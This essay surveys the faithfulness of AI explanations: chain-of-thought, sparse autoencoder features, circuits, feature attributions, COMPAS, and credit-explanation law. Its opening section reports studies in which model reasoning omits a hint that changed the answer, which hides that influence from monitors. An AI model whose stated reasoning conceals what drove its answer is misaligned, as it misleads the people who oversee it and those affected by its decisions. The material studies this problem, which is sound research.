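If a hint changed the model's answer, reasoning that omits the hint is incomplete. But the omission does not prove that the stated reasons are false or that they had no effect on the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make this argument in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* and support it with experiments. In their main tests on three small models, the reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint had switched the answer. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. In many settings this changed more than a fifth of the answers, so the reasoning had influenced those answers.

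They also divided the hint's effect into two parts. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, q the question, r the reasoning written without the hint, and r′ the reasoning written with it:

direct effect = p(q with hint, r) − p(q, r)

indirect effect = p(q, r′) − p(q, r)

The indirect effect measures what happens when the model receives the reasoning that the hint produced but not the hint itself. With the professor hint, this effect was clearly different from zero for all three models on every task. The reasoning therefore carried part of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

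This is good evidence that the text affects the answer, but the text can do so and still mislead the reader about the answer's cause. Suppose a loan file contains a note that the branch manager wants a refusal. The model writes a paragraph about the applicant's debts, and that paragraph makes a refusal more likely, so the debts did play a part. But if the model would have written a favourable paragraph without the note, an applicant who reads only about her debts does not learn that the note led to her refusal.

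Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning repeatedly, on the theory that a mention might be missing only because a short text cannot include everything. For one model with the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned the hint was close to 90%. That sounds reassuring, but if each sample has the same chance m of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention is

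1 − (1 − m)¹⁶

This reaches about 90% even when m is 13%, but a user normally sees one sample. For the small models, extra samples hardly helped with hints hidden in data tags or visual marks. Zaman and Srivastava take this contrast as evidence that the mentions are not just due to chance, but a very small m would also keep the curve nearly flat.

They acknowledge that the language model they used to detect mentions was unreliable. It found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Its answers matched their own labels 80% of the time, but these figures imply that always answering "no mention" would have matched slightly more often. The results held when they kept only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

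An omission is a failure for someone who monitors a model for hidden influences, even if the rest of the text is true. To test whether the written steps contributed to the answer, it is better to change or remove them than to search for a mention of the hint.

### Candidate features inside a network

Researchers can avoid relying on the model's own words by examining its internal activity. Since a single unit often responds to many unrelated things, they commonly use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity into simpler parts. If h is the list of activations at some point in the model, the autoencoder calculates

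z = σ(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h while keeping nearly all the entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, and the matching column of W₂ is its direction in the model's activation space. A person or another language model then labels the feature based on the texts that activate it.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as shared if it had a counterpart in the other autoencoder with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder weights. By this measure, 42% of features were shared for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B. Unshared features could still have convincing labels. For example, one autoencoder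 had a feature that responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but the other had nothing similar.

The language model is the same in each pair, so these differences come from the explanation method, as they do when someone reruns LIME. Earlier studies found more agreement. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, and Paulo and Belrose cite work in which over 90% of features recurred. Paulo and Belrose point out that those autoencoders were smaller and used an older design, and that this design was also more stable in their own tests.

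A larger experiment shows that many features do recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, changing only the seed, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Just over half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth reappeared in at most 5%. Their standard was easier to meet than Paulo and Belrose's, because a feature needed a match only in W₂ and several features could share the same match.

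The recurring features also had a larger effect on the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction, put the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next word. Removing recurring features worsened the predictions much more than removing four times as many of the features that rarely recurred. The fourfold difference was meant to compensate for recurring features being active more often, and it more than did so, since they were active only about 2.4 times as often.

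Features that rarely recur are not pure noise, because together they cover much the same region of the activation space in each run, just as two maps with differently angled grid lines can show the same ground. In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 true features in a two-dimensional region. The autoencoders found the region, but a feature learned there reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

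An autoencoder's stability also has to be weighed against its accuracy. With the older design, fewer than 1% of features were unstable, but the autoencoder accounted for at most 86% of the variation in GPT-2's activity, compared with 89% for the main design. In another test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features recurred across runs, yet automatic labels for them could still score highly. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned, and recurrence is a better check.

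### Several circuits for one behaviour

Features describe a model's activity at one point, but they do not explain how its parts work together (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). To explain how they do, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that reproduces most of the model's performance on a task.

Several circuits can explain a network's behaviour equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could test every possible circuit. One network's task was to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs was 1. Many different circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations. The researchers also tested proposed algorithms by changing the network's internal values, and two different algorithms passed perfectly.

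Whether this is a problem depends on the claim being made. If a network contains two pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, it is true that either one is sufficient but false that either one is the only mechanism. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation needs only to predict the network's behaviour or help people control it, so two different circuits can both be acceptable.

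Some differences between circuits are harmless. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the task of continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. They varied how common the words were, and the resulting circuits had different connections. But circuits found with rare words also worked for common ones, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same methods did detect a difference in a test network known to use separate components for two rules.

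Mahale changed the settings of the search and got a more troubling result. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small and turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and 73.2% of the pairs of statements disagreed. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common in the late layers.

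Differences in circuit size explain much of this disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, 27% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain real information, but unlike Makou and colleagues' circuits, they were not interchangeable. One likely reason for the difference is that Makou and colleagues used the same search method throughout. The 73.2% figure also weights every combination of settings equally, and just over half of the surviving circuits came from one of the four quality measures, which rejected almost no circuits. Better standards for choosing settings might reduce the disagreement. Mahale studied one small model and one task, so the rate for current models could be quite different.

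### Interventions and new inputs

Researchers can test a proposed mechanism by changing it and observing the output. Yavuz used questions that require an intermediate step. For example, answering one question about *The Lion King* with "Scar" requires first identifying Simba as the main character. Yavuz took the values of 12 chosen neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and copied them into the model as it processed the harder one. Across three models, the answer then began with the intermediate name in 26 of 32 cases. Copying the values of 12 random neurons never switched an answer.

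This confirms that the chosen neurons affect the answer, but usually not all of them are needed. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that four to eight neurons were enough for the *Lion King* question, depending on the model. For 17 of the 28 questions that the full group could switch, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough, judging by the models' scores for the two names.

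An intervention can also have a large effect without revealing what the neurons represent. In an experiment on capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their values with those from questions about other countries had almost no effect. The neurons were about equally active for every question. This suggests that they probably help the model answer this type of question without holding information about a particular country, which a comparison with random neurons would not have shown.

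Explanations of this kind may not hold for new inputs. Yavuz's groups of neurons had similar effects when a question was reworded, but much weaker effects on other questions. Makou and colleagues cite tests in which the best-known circuit for Mahale's sentence task failed systematically on some ordinary inputs.

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves how quickly such failures can appear when the inputs change. Suppose a simplified account and the true model have average errors within ε of each other, but the account's error is larger by at least δ on average in some region. If a share λ of new cases comes from that region and the rest resemble the old ones, the account's extra error is at least

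λδ − ε

With ε at 0.005 and δ at 0.5, the account looks almost perfect on the original data. If a fifth of new cases come from the bad region, the account's extra error is at least 0.095. Li concludes that no single simplified explanation stays valid under every change of inputs. The theorem does not give the probability of a damaging change, and an account that fails after such a change may still be accurate for the inputs on which researchers tested it.

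## How practitioners, courts and lenders use explanations

### What data scientists do when explanations disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction and see them contradict each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

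Twenty-one participants said that explanations disagree when their top features differ, 19 said so of opposite signs, and 18 of a different order among the top features. All but one thought the numbers in the explanations were not comparable between methods. One participant described a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy counted towards refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another. The participant would trust the same prediction given the first explanation but not the second.

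Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement. For example, one method might list the main influences on an applicant's risk as debts (+), income (+), age (−) and time in job (−), where a plus sign means the feature raised the risk. Another might list debts (+), income (−), time in job (−) and late payments (+). For the last two measures, the user chooses a set of features, here debts, income and time in job.

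| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top four that appear in both lists | 75% |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both at the same position | 50% |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both with the same sign | 50% |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 25% |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of chosen features in the same order | 100% |
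| Rank correlation | Correlation between the rankings of the chosen features | 1 |

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on COMPAS records, German Credit, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants. The gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with gradient × input, but the methods in one pair did not agree with those in the other. That fits Han and colleagues' account of how the methods alter the input. On news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 10% for the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over patches of the image, while the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad over pixels was 0.001.

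Some of these scores are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. The COMPAS data have seven features, so any two lists of five features must share at least three, and feature agreement cannot fall below 60%. Random lists would average 71%. In a news item of 44 words, about the average length, random rankings would put the same word in the same position about 2% of the time, so a rank agreement of 8% is better than chance.

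In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network to 25 people (the paper also says 24) from universities and companies. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient × input 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better, a criterion that favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

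Fourteen participants had met such disagreements at work. Seven used a personal rule, such as picking a favourite method, five had no way to decide, and only two proposed a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules or no way to decide, appears to come from 12 of these 14 people. Even a random sample of that size would give a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 96%, and these participants were volunteers, with those from industry coming from only three firms. "Arbitrary" is also too harsh for some of the rules. One participant distrusted the gradient because it might hold only very locally, which is a good reason if the question is about a large change.

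Wang and colleagues' later review of 181 business studies is a larger sample of practice, but it covers published research and cannot show how people at work choose between conflicting explanations.

### Whether people notice a bad explanation

Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani tested whether explanations could mislead people who understood bail decisions. Their model used race and gender, but some high-fidelity explanations, which closely matched its outputs, named only features correlated with those two. These explanations made participants much more willing to trust the model.

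People can also overlook a fault that an explanation reveals. In a randomised study that Sarah Jabbour and co-authors published in 2023, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Their accuracy without help was 73%. Predictions from a standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points with a heat map of the regions that influenced the model. Other predictions came from deliberately biased models, one of which gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Heat maps for these models could mark areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, such as bone, which gave clinicians a clue that something was wrong. The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without a heat map and 9.1 points with one, a difference that could easily be chance.

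Gagan Bansal and co-authors studied people working with an AI system about as accurate as they were, on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. People did better with the system's help than alone, but explanations helped no more than showing how confident the system was. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can distract people. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a linear model. People who saw the weights of a model with only two features were better at predicting its outputs. But showing the weights made people worse at noticing when the model had badly mispriced an unusual apartment, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

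These experiments used short tasks, and people who work with one system for months might learn its faults. Explanations may also still help people understand a model. The students in Liu and Zhang's experiment predicted a network's outputs much better when the rules included word order. But doctors mainly need to know when to overrule a model, which is a different skill from predicting its outputs.

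### Heat maps and radiologists' markings

Researchers often judge medical heat maps by comparing them with regions that doctors have outlined. Adriel Saporta and co-authors tested seven saliency methods this way in 2022, using ten conditions visible on chest X-rays. One group of radiologists outlined each condition, and a separate group marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. GradCAM generally located the conditions better than the other methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the human benchmark. GradCAM fell furthest behind the benchmark on small or irregularly shaped conditions, and did better when the network was more confident.

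Some of this gap may arise because the maps are coarse. The overlap score is the area marked by both the map and the radiologist, divided by the area marked by either. Suppose a map divides the X-ray into a ten-by-ten grid, so each cell covers 1% of the image, and an abnormality covers 0.2% and falls within one cell. Even if the map marks only that cell, its score is 0.2.

A mismatch may also arise because the network relies on the wrong feature. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. Luke Oakden-Rayner and co-authors found that a network for detecting collapsed lungs did much worse on patients without a drain, which suggests that it had partly learned to detect the drain. A faithful map of such a network would mark the drain and so score badly against a radiologist's outline of the collapsed lung, while an unfaithful map that marked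 the lung would score well.

Researchers can test the network directly to find out whether it or the map is at fault, for example by editing the drain out of the image and checking whether the output changes. For a doctor deciding whether to rely on the system, a mismatch is a reason for caution whichever is at fault.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores for thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It fitted a logistic regression that used race, sex, age band, number of earlier offences, type of charge and whether the person reoffended within two years to predict whether a defendant would get a medium or high score. In this model, a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge and no earlier offences, who did not reoffend within two years, had about an 18% chance of a medium or high score. For a black man of the same age group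 and with the same record, the chance was about 26%, or 45% higher.

Rudin reads this as a claim that COMPAS depends on race, and objects that the regression does not show what COMPAS computes. She argues that COMPAS probably depends on age nonlinearly, in a way ProPublica's model could not capture. Suppose a secret score ignores race and gives 10 points to anyone under 20 and 6 points to anyone aged 20 to 24. ProPublica put everyone under 25 in one band. If half of the black defendants in that band are under 20, but only a quarter of the white defendants are, the black defendants will average 8 points and the white defendants 7. In a regression that uses the band, the extra point will appear as an effect of race.

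Much of ProPublica's case does not depend on how COMPAS works. It reported that race was not among the 137 questions behind the scores. It also compared errors directly, without a surrogate model. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company that sold COMPAS answered that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Both findings can be true, because an imperfect score generally cannot equalise both error rates and reoffending rates at each score when the groups reoffend at different rates. ProPublica and the company disagreed about what makes a score fair, which no explanation of COMPAS could settle.

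ProPublica's data could show how scores and errors differed between groups, but not whether COMPAS used race or a stand-in for it, because ProPublica had neither the formula nor most of the defendants' answers. Fisher and colleagues narrowed the possibilities with a range of models, but they relied on an assumption about COMPAS that the same data could not confirm. Someone with the formula could change one answer at a time and see how the score changed.

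In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores in sentencing, although the defendant, Eric Loomis, could not see how the developer had calculated his. The court required reports containing the scores to warn judges that the developer keeps its method secret and that some studies had raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. The warning gives judges a reason for caution but does not help a defendant show that his own score is wrong.

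### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

A refused applicant has a stronger right to reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require the lender to state its principal reasons, and "you did not reach the qualifying score" is not enough. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sets out the details. The lender must include every factor that was a principal reason, even if that factor's connection with creditworthiness is unclear. But it need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A letter can therefore list "income" without stating whom the lender compared the applicant with.

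The same circular said that a model's complexity did not excuse inaccurate reasons for refusing credit. It described post-hoc explanations as approximations whose accuracy lenders must be able to validate, and warned that this might be impossible for less interpretable models. Compliance Cohort's *CFPB Releases Winter 2025 Edition of Supervisory Highlights* reports that examiners found some car lenders using machine-learning credit scores without validating how they selected the reasons. The examiners told these lenders to test their methods.

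The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register (2025) notice, the bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it was reducing its enforcement. The legal duty remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, but the changes listed in GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, concern other matters, such as disparate impact. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports a new "Circular 2026-03" with much the same content as the withdrawn one. This may be a mistaken reference to Circular 2022-03, since CFPB's *Recent updates* lists no circular with the new title as of early December 2026.

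Other authorities have done little to fill the gap. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for examining banks' use of AI. It covers credit decisions but sets no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The advocacy group Better Markets says the framework ignores the risk of AI refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason, and it wants independent audits of lending models, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Audits seem the more useful demand, because lenders already have to give reasons, and checking those reasons is harder.

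A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used in refusing them, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). A list of data is easier to verify than a ranking of reasons, but it does not show which items affected the decision.

An unstable ranking can change what a US notice says. Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons, but its official interpretation advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Suppose SHAP attributes a refused applicant's extra risk as follows:

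| Factor | Points of risk |
|---|---|
| Heavy debts | 12 |
| Low income | 8 |
| Late payments | 4.1 |
| Several new accounts | 4.0 |
| Short time in job | 3.9 |

If reruns shift each figure by a few tenths of a point, every letter will name debts and income, but the other two reasons will vary among the last three factors, so each of those will be missing from roughly a third of the letters. One purpose of the notice is to let people correct mistakes. If her file wrongly includes someone else's late payments, about one letter in three will give her no reason to check. The bank would do better to name all five factors.

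### European duties to explain

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In the leading case, described in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to learn "the procedure and principles actually applied" and how Dun & Bradstreet had used which of her data. The company could not comply by just handing over the algorithm, but it did not have to describe every step of the calculation.

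The words "actually applied" suggest that an explanation must be faithful, because a plausible account of some other procedure would not satisfy them. The court also suggested that a company might explain how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. That is easier to check than a claim that income was the "main" reason. But the ruling does not prescribe a method or a test of accuracy. SmarterArticles cites a Polish legal scholar who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction".

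The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds two duties for high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals. Providers must make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, which helps the bank more than the applicant. Applicants also have a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Most high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

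A revised consumer credit directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, also lets borrowers request a comprehensible explanation of an automated credit assessment and a human review. The GDPR is the strongest basis for a request by a borrower refused credit in late 2026, because the Court of Justice has already ruled on what it requires.

### When the explainer has a stake in the outcome

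A bank that explains a refusal knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish such adversarial settings from cooperative ones, such as engineers debugging their own model, where everyone wants the most informative explanation. They argue that local post-hoc explanations are useful in cooperative settings but pointless or even harmful in adversarial ones.

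Their argument holds even if the bank does not lie. Explanation methods disagree, each has settings that someone must choose, and there is usually no agreed correct answer to check the results against. The bank can therefore pick the explanation that suits it, and the applicant cannot tell that it had others to choose from. In the toy model from the first section, the bank could truthfully give either debts or income as the main reason by changing the comparison. If one of those reasons might support a complaint of discrimination, the bank has a motive to give the other.

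Bordt and colleagues also doubt that an outside examiner could solve the problem by testing explanations. An examiner who sees only decisions and explanations can at best check that the two are consistent. One who can run the model would learn more by testing its decisions directly, which makes the explanations redundant. Bordt and colleagues conclude that if society is unwilling to leave the bank any discretion, it must forbid black boxes for that use. Otherwise, the case for allowing one depends on how well outsiders can audit it.

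Regulators could narrow the bank's choice by specifying the method, the settings and the comparison group in advance. Regulation B does not do this, because its official interpretation allows more than one method. Even under such rules, the bank could choose among equally accurate models, which is the abuse that worried Hancox-Li.

As Bordt and colleagues say, direct tests are the better way to look for discrimination, because they can cover thousands of applicants. But an individual applicant also wants to know what she could change, and the bank can be selective there too. With the earlier limit of 24%, the refused applicant in the toy model could qualify by cutting her debt load to 0.4 or her income shortfall to 0.16, and the bank could truthfully mention only one of these options. She could avoid this by asking her own question, such as whether the bank would have approved her with half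 her current debts. An auditor with access to the same version of the model can check the answer.
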